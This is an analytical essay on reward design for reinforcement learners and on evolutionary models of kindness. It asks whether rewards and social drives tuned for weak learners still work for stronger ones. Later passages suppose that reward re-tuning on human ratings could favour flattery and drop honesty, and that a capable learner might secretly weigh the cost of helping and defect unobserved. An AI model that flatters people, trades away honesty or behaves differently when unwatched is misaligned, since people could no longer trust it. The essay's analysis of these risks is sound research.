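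Booth and colleagues included only expert rewards whose best policy was the right one when food and water were close together. By that test, all 107 rewards describe the same goal, but their rankings under different algorithms had almost nothing in common. The rewards differed mainly in how quickly each algorithm could learn from them. So a reward that describes the goal correctly can be safe to keep and still be a poor choice for a new learner, at least until that learner has had enough time to learn.

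A reward that compensates for the learner's limits, such as the one Sorg tuned for an agent with a short lifetime, should do worse when the learner changes because it never described the goal. The flawed rewards of Pan and colleagues are a third kind because they describe a slightly wrong goal. A weak learner does acceptably with them because it cannot pursue that goal well enough for the difference to show.

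The best evidence for the distinction comes from the rewards that Booth and colleagues found to be best for each learner. Among the 107 rewards, the best for both PPO and A2C was the objective reward, which is 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Among the 5,196, the best for the Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 was 0.5 without hunger and −0.05 with it, whether or not the learner was thirsty. This is the objective reward on a different scale and with a constant added. For the Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.5, which gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps away, the best reward also depended on thirst. It was −1 when the learner was hungry, 0 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 1 when it was neither.

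The far-sighted learner did best with a reward for the goal alone, while the short-sighted one also needed a thirst term, as expected if the thirst term makes up for short-sightedness. But this is a single comparison on one small task, and in the original experiment by Singh and colleagues, the best reward included a thirst term even at a discount factor of 0.99. Their learner had 75,000 steps to learn in, compared with 400,000 here, so the thirst term may also have made up for a lack of time.

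None of the other three studies can separate the two kinds of reward. Zheng and colleagues' reward network combines everything in one number, Pan and colleagues tested only errors about the goal, and Yuan and colleagues compared exploration bonuses. A direct test would be to tune a reward with separate terms on a weak learner, give that reward to a stronger learner, and then remove the terms one at a time.

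Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write down two rewards, one that defines the task and one that is treated as a setting of the learner, like its learning rate. They note that automated methods usually search for a reward first and then freeze it while improving the rest of the learner, and they suggest tuning the reward and the rest of the learner together. When the learner changes, the designer would keep the task definition and retune the other reward.

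## Methods that re-tune the reward as the learner changes

A designer who improves a learner can solve the optimal reward problem again for the new version. But if the learner keeps changing, the brute-force search used in the early experiments would take far too long. Later methods instead adjust the reward gradually while the learner acts, guided by the objective reward it collects.

### Passing the gradient through the planner

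Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which they believed was the first method to improve a reward within a single life. It works for learners that plan, like the worm-hunting bird. The bird's internal reward R is a weighted sum of features, such as eating and the recency bonus, and PGRD changes the weights.

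Before each move, the bird uses its model T to work out a planned value for every action a, given its observation o:

    Q_0(o, a) = R(o, a)
    Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ · Σ T(o′ | o, a) · [highest Q_(d−1) available in o′]

The sum runs over the possible next observations o′, and d is the planning depth. The bird then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(τ · Q_d), where a larger τ makes it favor the best action more strongly. The weights therefore determine its behavior much as the parameters of a policy would, with a planner in between. Methods for improving policy parameters by trial and error already existed, and PGRD applies one of them to the weights:

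1. The bird plans with the current weights and takes an action.
2. PGRD calculates how a small increase in each weight would have changed the logarithm of that action's probability.
3. It adds the results to a running record z, which fades by a factor β at every step, so recent actions count most.
4. When the objective reward r arrives, PGRD changes the weights by α · r · z, where α sets the step size.

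Step 2 is the hardest because it has to go through the planner. Raising a feature's weight raises an action's planned value by the discounted amount of that feature the bird expects after the action. These amounts follow the same recursion as the planned values, so the planner can compute both in one pass.

Suppose the bird expects no eating and 0.9 units of recency bonus if it goes left, and 0.5 units of eating and 0.2 of recency bonus if it goes right. If it is equally likely to choose either, the averages are 0.25 for eating and 0.55 for recency. When the bird goes left and finds a worm, PGRD raises the weight on recency in proportion to 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. It lowers the weight on eating in proportion to 0.25, because a higher weight on eating would have made the bird more likely to go right.

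Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local maximum of the score, if the model stays fixed and α shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. But once its steps are tiny, the method cannot follow a learner that is still changing. They kept α constant in their experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover those runs. The bird's model often improved during its life, but its planning depth never changed, so they did not test what happens after a sudden upgrade.

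They also prove that a reward with a separate number for every observation and action can make up for any model, however bad. To make the bird rate its actions by some chosen score C(o, a), the reward has to be

    R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ · Σ T(o′ | o, a) · [highest C available in o′]

The second term cancels what the planner will add based on its model. Sorg and colleagues tested this with birds whose fixed model left out the walls between the corridors. PGRD still brought them to the best behavior at every planning depth, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and birds that did not plan learned fastest. Because T appears in the reward, a designer who later corrected the model would have to re-tune the reward, which would otherwise keep cancelling errors the planner no longer made.

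### Learners that adjust a policy directly

PGRD needs a planner. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the idea to learners that have no planner and adjust a policy with parameters θ. A second neural network, with parameters η, outputs an intrinsic reward for each action. After each stretch of experience the method changes both:

    θ′ = θ + α · [gradient of (task reward + λ · intrinsic reward) with respect to θ]
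    η′ = η + β · [gradient of task reward at θ′] · [change in θ′ per unit change in η]

The first line is the ordinary learning step, and the second applies the chain rule to it. A higher intrinsic reward at some step would have made the learner more likely to repeat the actions it took at that step and before it. If making those actions more likely would have raised the task score, the method raises the intrinsic reward at that step. Otherwise, it lowers it. Researchers call this gradient a meta-gradient because it runs through the learning step.

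The learned reward improved the score in all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 settings for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary learner kept its default settings. They did not tune the settings this way for five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of these robots and hurt the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. When trained on the intrinsic reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better.

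The gradient runs through a single learning step, so it favors rewards that help soon. This method and PGRD also learn only from objective reward the learner has already received. In the Boxes experiment, nothing would have led either method to reward the learner for opening boxes before food appeared.

### Whether the search is worth its computing time

A better reward may not be worth the computing time needed to find it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) defines weak mitigation as the case where some reward leads a learner to a higher score than the objective reward does, however long that reward takes to find. Strong mitigation occurs when a learner that spends part of its computing time finding a reward beats the best learner that spends the same total time pursuing the objective reward directly.

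In Bratman and colleagues' nested architecture, an actor plans and moves, and a critic chooses the actor's reward function at every step. The critic receives the objective reward, while the actor tries to maximise the reward the critic chose. They tried several kinds of critic, including PGRD. Another, called AtEase, picks from a fixed list and keeps each reward for a while before evaluating it. A third uses Q-learning and treats each reward function as an action, so it can choose different rewards in different states.

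The ordinary learner can use the time that the critic would take to plan more deeply or to simulate more possible futures. Bratman and colleagues measured how much processor time each design used per decision:

| Task | Actor's model | When the nested learner did better |
|---|---|---|
| Small worm grid | – | Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
| Larger worm grid with pits | Given | Below about 8 milliseconds |
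| Larger worm grid with pits | Learned during life | At all settings tested |
| Worm grid with dark rooms | Given, but wrong | Below about 2 milliseconds |
| Worm grid with dark rooms | Learned, but wrong | At all settings tested |
| Taxi that delivers passengers | Given | Below about 4 milliseconds |

In the small grid, a bird that planned eleven steps ahead acted optimally with the objective reward, so searching for another reward only wasted time. A designer with enough computing time would stop re-tuning and give the bird the objective reward. In Othello, a far larger game, the nested learner needed nearly twice as much time per move as an ordinary learner with the same planning settings. It still won more often when both had the same time, because its learned reward for board positions made shallower planning good enough.

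The learners that built their own models also improved as they went. On the worm grids, the critic's exploration bonuses helped them learn the model faster. But in the taxi task, the Q-learning critic did badly when the actor was learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest this happened because the actor was changing, so the same reward could lead to different behavior later. Their guarantee for AtEase assumes that the average score under each reward settles in a finite time, which may not hold for a learner that keeps improving.

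They also note that weak mitigation can be enough in practice if the designer uses the reward for long enough to spread out the effort of the search. Frequent upgrades to the learner shorten the time each reward stays in use.

### Adjusting a weight or a whole reward

Some methods keep a given exploration bonus and change only how much it counts. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, train two policies at once, one on the task reward alone and one on this mixture:

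    reward = (1 + w) · task reward + bonus

If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, the method raises w, which makes the bonus matter less. If it earns more, w falls towards zero. The aim is a policy that follows the bonus only as far as it can without losing task reward, which would remove the harm that a lasting bonus can do to a better learner. But the first policy is only as good as the learner can make it, and if both policies miss a better strategy, w does not change.

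Across 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimate that their method has a 65 per cent chance of beating a learner with no bonus, compared with 49 per cent for the same bonus at a fixed weight. They estimate a 59 per cent chance that it beats a bonus that shrinks on a preset schedule. In most games, w rose as the learner improved, but in some it fell late in training because the learner needed to explore again, so neither a fixed weight nor a steadily shrinking bonus suits every game.

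Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, re-tune more of the reward. They start from a hint that the designer has written, such as a bonus for speed, and learn how much to use it in each state:

    reward = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · task reward + φ₃(s) · hint

The outer level evaluates φ by the task reward that the trained policy earns. Gupta and colleagues avoid tracing a reward's effect through every learning step by using the fact that a fully trained learner's average update is zero. If the reward shifts slightly, the policy moves to a nearby point where the average update is zero again, and they can use this condition to calculate how far it moves without recording the steps in between.

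In one test, a learner balancing a pole received a deliberately bad hint, a reward for copying a poor policy. Adding the hint directly to the task reward led to a score of 9 out of 500, while the tuned combination scored about 476. With a good hint, direct addition did slightly better, at 499 against 487. In a grid where the hint gave a reward of 50 for passing through the center and the goal gave 100, the tuned reward penalised the center, so the learner did not circle there.

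The outer level also favors rewards that work with a small discount factor, that is, rewards that compensate for a learner's short-sightedness. Gupta and colleagues want this because immediate feedback speeds up learning.

Judging a reward by the trained policy ignores how long training takes. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) goes further and scores each reward by the policy that is optimal under it. A learner that always reaches the optimal policy lacks most of the limits that compensating rewards make up for, so this approach can correct which policy a reward leads to but does little to address how quickly a slow learner gets there.

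*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) avoids some of the problem by optimizing its base policy only for the task. Several exploratory policies each pursue their own intrinsic reward, and the method uses the task reward they find to improve the base policy. Any bias in the intrinsic rewards can still affect what the learner discovers, but it doesn't change the base policy's objective.

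A worked example in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) redesigns the reward at each step for the learner's current policy. The first reward penalises the worst action, and the learner drops that action and chooses at random among the rest. The next reward penalises the two worst actions, and so on. A fixed reward that penalised every action except the best would also work for this simple learner, so the example does not show that the reward has to change.

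Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares many methods that revise an added reward during learning. None of the methods that choose the reward by measured performance guarantees that the best policy for the original objective stays the best. Potential-based shaping has that guarantee, but performance-driven methods are not limited to rewards of that form. Bahrpeyma presents this as a gap in the methods reviewed and sees no proof that the guarantee is incompatible with choosing rewards by performance. How fast a reward can change without destabilising the learner is also unresolved.

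Language models can also run the outer search. In Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, and a separate learner trains on each. The system keeps the reward with the best result and asks the language model to revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button led to success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Each round requires new training, so this approach suits occasional upgrades better than constant change.

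### One reward for many learners

Instead of re-tuning, a designer could look for one reward that works for learners of different abilities. The optimal reward problem then needs an average over learners as well as over environments:

    r*(D) = argmax over r in R of  E[ F(h) ],
            where A is drawn from D, M is drawn from P,
            and h is the life of A, using r, in M

D is a probability distribution over learners that may differ in planning depth, memory or lifespan. As with a single learner, r*(D) is guaranteed to do at least as well as the objective reward on average over D, but it may do worse for a particular learner.

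Fish-or-Bait gives an idea of the compromise. The following scores are rough calculations from Sorg's results for learners that live 20,000 or 50,000 steps:

| Reward | 20,000 steps | 50,000 steps | Average, half short-lived | Average, three-quarters short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for worms | 800 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Tuned for fish | 590 | 2,810 | 1,700 | 1,145 |
| Objective plus best constant | 800 | 2,360 | 1,580 | 1,190 |

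If half the learners are short-lived, the fishing reward has the highest average, though the short-lived learners would do better with the objective reward. If three-quarters are short-lived, the objective reward is the best of the three, because both tuned rewards are too specialised for that mixture.

A reward that depended on the learner's remaining time could lead short-lived learners to worms and long-lived ones to fish. Such a reward would average about 1,800 in the half-and-half case. This works only if the machine can measure the ability that the reward depends on and the search has covered the relevant range of that ability. No search can score a learner that nobody can yet build or simulate, so a good average over today's learners doesn't guarantee a good result for a much more capable one.

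### When nobody can score the objective

All of these methods depend on measuring the objective, and those that re-tune during learning require a measurement at every stage. PGRD multiplies each change by the objective reward, and Chen and colleagues' method compares the task scores of two policies. Bratman and colleagues state that the optimal reward problem assumes a known objective. Measuring the objective is easy when it is a game score or the number of worms eaten, but Zheng and colleagues mention human satisfaction as a case where even defining a reward may be hard.

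A designer who wants a learner to treat people well has to score it by a substitute, such as ratings, approval or the absence of complaints. Developers of language models do something similar when they update a reward model with people's preferences between the current model's answers. Re-tuning then fits the reward to whatever those preferences favor. If people rate flattery highly, a PGRD-like method would raise the weight on features that lead to flattery. Repeating the process as the learner improved would not correct this, because flattery would still score well.

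Robots offer a simpler case of the same difficulty. In a small study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched videos of trained robots. They agreed more on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). For simple tasks with a robot arm, human ratings of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. For robots that assist patients, the correlation was only 0.36, probably because success depends on things that are hard to see, such as how hard the robot presses.

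One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pushed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored low on a second measure from the same tests, one designed to reflect human preferences. A second measure can therefore reveal problems that the first misses, as long as it covers the right kind of harm and the designer does not also tune the reward to it.

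Delay also makes the score less useful. Some effects of treating people badly, such as lost trust, may appear only much later. In PGRD, with β at 0.99, the highest value Sorg and colleagues tried, an action from a thousand steps ago has about 0.004 per cent of the influence of the latest one. If harm appeared after that long, the method would mostly adjust the reward in response to the learner's recent actions.

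Re-tuning could also remove a useful reward. Gupta and colleagues designed their method to discard hints that lower the task score. Suppose the hint is a reward for honesty, and honest answers sometimes get lower ratings. The method would then reduce the weight on honesty, just as it discarded the bad hint in the pole-balancing task, because it cannot distinguish a misleading hint from a good one whose value the score doesn't reflect.

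The designer could re-tune only the parts of the reward with measurable effects, such as exploration bonuses, and leave unchanged the rewards for how the learner treats people, so that a flawed score couldn't lead to their removal. But those rewards would have been set for the earlier learner, and the designer would have no score to check whether they still led a more capable one to treat people well.

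## Social drives that depend on the limits of the actor

The rewards that made an earlier learner kind may or may not do the same for a better one, depending on why kindness was useful to the earlier learner. If a social drive helped early humans only because they lacked some ability, it is a compensating reward, and a learner that has the ability may do better without it.

People seem kinder than self-interest requires. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travelers who tip in restaurants abroad that they never plan to visit again. In the dictator game, an anonymous player divides real money with a stranger and often gives some away. The game is played only once, the stranger is not a relative and cannot repay the gift, and nobody else will hear about it.

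Evolutionary models usually represent helping with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but in a one-off meeting each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. If the two meet repeatedly, helping can benefit the helper because the other may help in return. Three models explain how evolution could still favor helping in one-off meetings. In the first, players cannot be sure that a meeting is one-off. In the second, finding out takes effort. In the third, partners notice whether a player is calculating.

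### Meetings that might not be the last

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation the agents paired up to play the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs played a single round, and the others kept playing for a random number of rounds. An agent either defected throughout or played tit for tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Agents with more points left more offspring. The model had no relatives or reputations.

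Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and that repeated meetings last ten rounds on average. An agent then earns:

| | One-off meeting | Repeated meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 20 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Helping in a one-off meeting wastes 1 point. Defecting against a cooperative partner in a repeated meeting earns 3 points instead of 20, a loss of 17. Let q be the probability that the meeting is repeated. With a partner who cooperates, helping pays when

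    17 · q > 1 · (1 − q),   that is, when q > 1/18, or 5.6 per cent

An agent should therefore help a stranger even if it is 90 per cent sure that they will never meet again.

The agents had to judge q from a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated meetings. The cue followed a bell curve in each kind of meeting, and the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, determined how easily an agent could tell the meetings apart. In the first set of simulations, the agents calculated the odds perfectly and then believed whichever kind of meeting was more likely. They inherited a probability of helping when they believed a meeting was one-off, which started near zero and could evolve.

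When the distance is 2 and both kinds of meeting are equally common, an agent that believes a meeting is one-off is wrong 16 per cent of the time. The agents evolved to help in 96 per cent of the meetings they believed were one-off. At a distance of 3, they were wrong 7 per cent of the time and helped in 47 per cent of these meetings. That error rate is just above the break-even point for helping, so selection for helping was weak, which probably explains why helping did not spread further.

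Delton and colleagues repeated the simulations with many combinations of benefits, meeting lengths and shares of one-off meetings. The distance between the cues explained only 1.1 per cent of the variation in how much the agents helped, whereas each of the other factors explained between 2 and 33 per cent. But they tried only distances of 1, 2 and 3, so this result does not show that better judgment has little effect on generosity at larger distances. At a distance of 4, the belief that a meeting is one-off is wrong 2.3 per cent of the time, and with ten-round meetings helping is no longer worthwhile. Helping stays worthwhile at larger distances when relationships are longer. If repeated meetings last 100 rounds, it is worthwhile as long as the belief is wrong more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, which is true at a distance of 5 but not at 6.

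### Kindness in the reward or in the belief

In the second set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution shaped how they formed those beliefs. Each agent inherited a threshold and treated a meeting as repeated if the cue was above it. The threshold fell until the agents needed very strong evidence to believe that a meeting was one-off. With the same benefits, ten rounds and a distance of 2, they helped in about 60 per cent of one-off meetings and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

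Agents in both populations are kind to strangers, but for different reasons. Those in the first population help even though they know they will probably never see the stranger again, as if helping were rewarding in itself. Those in the second help because they expect to meet again.

The difference matters if the agents later learn to read the cues better. The next table shows how often an agent helps in one-off meetings if it evolved at a distance of 2 and keeps its inherited numbers as the cues become clearer. The last column is for an agent with no inherited kindness, which uses the odds and the stakes to work out whether helping benefits it. These figures are hand calculations from the model, not simulation results.

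| Distance between the cues | Inherited willingness to help | Inherited threshold for belief | Calculates what pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 60% | 66% |
| 3 | 96% | 40% | 29% |
| 4 | 96% | 23% | 10% |
| 6 | 96% | 4% | 1% |

When information improves, an agent with kindness in its reward keeps helping, to its own disadvantage, much as the inherited taste in Samuelson and Swinkels's model persisted after the error it corrected was gone. An agent with kindness in its beliefs mostly stops helping, although nobody changed the threshold. The calculating agent also stops helping, and does so faster.

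The calculating agent also shows that the generosity in the first column makes up for two limits. The generous agent has poor information, and it uses that information crudely, turning the odds into a yes-or-no belief and ignoring how much is at stake. At a distance of 2, an agent that had the same cue but weighed the stakes would help strangers in 66 per cent of one-off meetings instead of 97 per cent. Better reasoning alone would therefore remove some of the generosity, even if the cues did not improve.

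Delton and colleagues suspect that natural selection shaped both motives and beliefs in humans, but the evidence they cite does not distinguish between the two. Most participants in one-off games say they believe the experimenter when told the game is one-off, which fits the idea that selection made kindness itself rewarding. Yet people give more when they see a stylized picture of eyes and less when the procedure makes anonymity obvious. This would make sense if some part of the brain still estimated that the game might not be one-off, so the beliefs participants report may differ from the estimate that controls their choices.

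Zefferman disputes this explanation in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, arguing that the model instead demonstrates the benefits of a psychology built around social norms. The explanation depends heavily on the assumption that an agent must choose between tit for tat and defecting forever. Suppose that an agent could defect in the first round and, if the pair met again, cooperate from then on. A tit-for-tat partner would punish it for one round and then resume cooperation, if the agent kept cooperating. On the numbers above, the agent would average 18.3 points instead of 20, so mistaking a repeated meeting for a single one would lose it 1.7 points instead of 17. Helping a stranger would then be worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again were above 37 per cent. The value of a generous first move therefore depends on partners not forgiving a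 defection and agents being unable to make amends.

### Cooperating before thinking

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models agents that can act on intuition or deliberate. An agent's intuitive response is the same in every meeting. An agent that deliberates gives up some payoff to learn for certain whether the meeting is one-off or allows the partner to reciprocate, and chooses accordingly. The amount it must give up varies at random from one meeting to the next, and each agent inherits the most it is willing to give up.

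Evolution favored only two types of agent. One defects by intuition and never deliberates. The other cooperates by intuition but sometimes deliberates, and then defects if the meeting is one-off. As *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) sums up the finding, selection never favors deliberation that overrides an impulse to defect, but it can favor deliberation that undermines cooperation.

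Suppose helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. Suppose also that 60 per cent of meetings allow reciprocity, so that defecting gains nothing, and the other 40 per cent are one-off. Deliberating lowers the agent's payoff by an amount equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An agent that cooperates by intuition gains from deliberating only in one-off meetings, where it can avoid the loss of 1 by not helping, so deliberating is worth 0.4 on average. The agent therefore deliberates when doing so would lower its payoff by less than 0.4, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise helps without thinking. As a result, it helps in 60 per cent of one-off meetings and in all meetings that allow reciprocity.

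An agent with a selfish intuition would have to deliberate to benefit from reciprocity. The benefit would be so large that the agent would always deliberate, at an average cost of 0.5, and it would earn 2.26 per meeting among the intuitive cooperators, who earn 2.44. If reciprocity is rare, say in 20 per cent of meetings, a selfish intuition is better. Deliberating in order to cooperate then gains an agent at most 0.2 · 3 = 0.6, and only if its partner cooperates too. If both deliberate only when the cost is below 0.6, each finds a cooperative partner less often, so the gain falls to 0.36. They then deliberate less often, which lowers the gain again, and this continues until nobody deliberates. The argument relies on deliberation sometimes costing more than 0.6. If it never did, agents could all deliberate and cooperate in the meetings that allow reciprocity.

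Here the kindness sits in a habit. The agent has no taste for helping and no false belief about the partner, just a response that is right often enough to spare it the effort of thinking. A better learner, for which thinking is cheap, needs the habit less:

| | Helps in one-off meetings | Average points per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays up to 1 to deliberate | 60% | 2.44 |
| One agent deliberates for free, the others as before | 0% (the one agent) | 2.76 (the one agent) |
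| Everyone deliberates for free | 0% | 1.80 |

The agent that improves gains 0.32 points per meeting by no longer helping strangers. Once everyone has improved, they all earn less than they did when careful thought was harder, because nobody helps in one-off meetings any more. Reciprocal relationships don't change, since a careful thinker cooperates there too.

In *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) relaxed the extreme assumptions that deliberation is perfect and intuition ignores context, and found that deliberating still undermined cooperation in social dilemmas. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* found that selection favored cooperative intuitions more strongly when agents interacted within a structured population.

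### Tests with human players

If the model is right, people who have to decide quickly should cooperate more than people who have time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). Groups of four could contribute money to a common pool, and participants who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) later repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories, following a plan fixed in advance. They found no effect when they compared everyone assigned to the two conditions. The hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that waited, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. About two thirds of the hurried participants had missed the deadline. When the replicators left out everyone who broke the time rule, as the original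 study had, the hurried group contributed 10.4 points more. They attributed this difference to selection, not time pressure, because people who answer in time may differ from those who don't, and the exclusion removes the slow ones from only the hurried group.

Other methods have not settled whether intuition favors cooperation. Some researchers keep people's minds busy with a second task, which should also push them towards intuition. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that this made participants cooperate less, contrary to the prediction. Costa, Arantes and Keating (2022), in *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, found some support for the prediction. Intuitive processing seemed to favor cooperation during the first 50 rounds of their game, and cooperation fell as the rounds went on, which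 they interpret as learning. Other studies infer intuition from fast answers. Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, warn that comparing average decision times without a model of how people reach a decision can lead to wrong conclusions.

According to *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, deliberation does not reduce helping when helping is in the helper's own interest. This fits Bear and Rand's model, in which an agent who deliberates still cooperates if the partner can reciprocate, better than it fits the simpler idea that thinking makes people selfish.

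The replication leaves little support for the claim that a few seconds of thought make people noticeably less kind to strangers. It does not rule out that human kindness began as a habit like the one in the model. These experiments vary thinking time by seconds in adults with ordinary abilities, which is a tiny change compared with the improvement from one generation of learners to the next.

### Cooperating without looking at the cost

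In both models so far, helping strangers is a mistake that a better informed agent would avoid. In *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015), an agent is worth trusting because it does not know the cost of helping. In their example, people value a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how many pages it has.

The model is a repeated game. In each round, player 1 receives a closed envelope showing how tempting it is to defect, which is low with probability p and high otherwise. Player 1 can open the envelope or leave it closed, and then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and either continues or ends the relationship. If player 2 continues, another round follows with probability w.

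Player 1 gets a payoff of a from cooperating and a larger payoff from defecting, which is c_l when the temptation is low and c_h when it is high. Player 2 gains b when player 1 cooperates, but loses so much when player 1 defects that player 2 would rather have no relationship than one with a partner who defects whenever the temptation is high.

Two kinds of cooperation can be stable. If player 1 never looks and player 2 ends the relationship as soon as player 1 does, the condition is

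    a / (1 − w) ≥ p · c_l + (1 − p) · c_h

If player 1 looks but cooperates anyway, and player 2 leaves only after a defection, the condition is

    a / (1 − w) ≥ c_h

The left-hand side is the value of the whole relationship to player 1. For cooperation to hold, this value must outweigh the average temptation if the player does not look, and the largest temptation if the player does. When it falls between the two, cooperation holds only if the player does not look.

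Hoffman and colleagues prove these conditions in general. For example, if a = 1 and w = 0.9, a relationship lasts ten rounds on average and is worth 10 to player 1. Suppose the temptation is 2 in 80 per cent of rounds and 30 in the rest, which averages 7.6. Player 2 gains 1 from cooperation and loses 5 from defection. The table lists player 1's points first, then player 2's.

| Player 1 | Player 2 leaves if player 1 looks | Player 2 leaves only after a defection |
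|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Looks and cooperates if the temptation is low | 6.8, −0.2 | 24.3, −0.7 |
| Always defects | 7.6, −5 | 7.6, −5 |

If player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks in the envelope, player 1 does best to keep it closed. If player 2 leaves only after a defection, player 1 can look and defect when the temptation is high, but player 2 then loses from the relationship and would do better to end it at once.

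Hoffman and colleagues also let strategies spread through two populations in proportion to their success. Starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of a, the populations settled into one of the two forms of cooperation or into permanent defection. This process also describes some kinds of learning and requires no conscious calculation. The researchers suggest that people experience the result as a gut feeling, emotion or ideology, so calculating what they would lose by helping a friend feels wrong. In their account, someone can be an authentic altruist, helping only for the sake of others' welfare, because the trust this earns outweighs the occasional heavy loss.

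The kindness here is mainly a habit of attention, which a feeling about looking may maintain. What a better learner would do depends on which ability improves. If it learns to look without anyone noticing, it is in the situation shown in the right-hand column of the table, where its score rises from 10 to 24.3 and its partner's falls from 10 to slightly below zero. People can often detect hesitation. Hoffman and colleagues list slower reactions, wider pupils, a faster heartbeat and sometimes blushing as signs, and they cite an experiment in which people judged someone who returned a lost wallet at once more favorably than someone who hesitated first. A learner that thinks fast might show none of these signs.

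A very good predictor may not be able to avoid looking, since it can estimate how much it would give up to do a favor as soon as someone asks. If partners know this, a closed envelope no longer reassures them, and cooperation has to meet the stricter condition. In the example, the relationship would have to last at least 30 rounds on average instead of 7.6. A learner that lives longer, or expects to deal with the same people for longer, could still meet this condition.

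Hoffman and colleagues extend the idea to one-off meetings by letting player 1 look to find out how likely the relationship is to continue. People may then have learned or evolved not to consider whether anyone is watching, because others trust those who don't. Unlike the model of Delton and colleagues, this predicts that people will feel it is wrong to check whether a meeting is one-off. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) derive a similar preference for people who do not calculate, but in a game without repeated rounds. They reason that a player who does not look at the payoffs signals that a high temptation will not sway them, which makes them a more attractive partner.

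### Stronger learners in simulated dilemmas

The three models compare decision-making methods that evolution has already shaped. Researchers study how ability changes social behavior during learning by using sequential social dilemmas, video-game versions of the prisoner's dilemma where helping and harming take many steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced them in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and varied the learners in two games.

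In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns more if both wolves are nearby. Each learner was a separate neural network trained by Q-learning on its own rewards, which included no social term. Leibo and colleagues measured how often the players in Gathering fired at each other and how often the wolves hunted alone.

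| Change to the learners | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More aggression | Less lone hunting |
| More weight on future rewards | More aggression | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less aggression | Less lone hunting |

The larger network made players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity went into whichever behavior was harder to learn. In Gathering, a player can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but hitting a moving opponent takes skill. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only has to catch the prey, while wolves hunting together must also adjust to each other.

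Greater weight on future rewards encouraged aggression in Gathering for a different reason. Removing the other player brings more reward only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself, so a short-sighted learner has little reason to do it. When apples grew back quickly enough, even far-sighted learners left each other alone. The store of experience made players better at dodging the beam and helped wolves coordinate.

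Some of the peace in Gathering thus came from players' poor aim. The players had no social drive, and the peace ended when they improved. Any test of a social reward on weak learners therefore risks attributing peaceful behavior to the reward when it comes from a lack of skill. Only testing a stronger learner with the same reward would show which one caused the behavior.

### An outer search for social rewards

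Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran an outer search over social rewards in two five-player games. In Harvest, apples grow back only where some are left, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless a player leaves them to clean a river, and the cleaner gets no reward for doing so. Learners that pursue only their own apples fail in both games.

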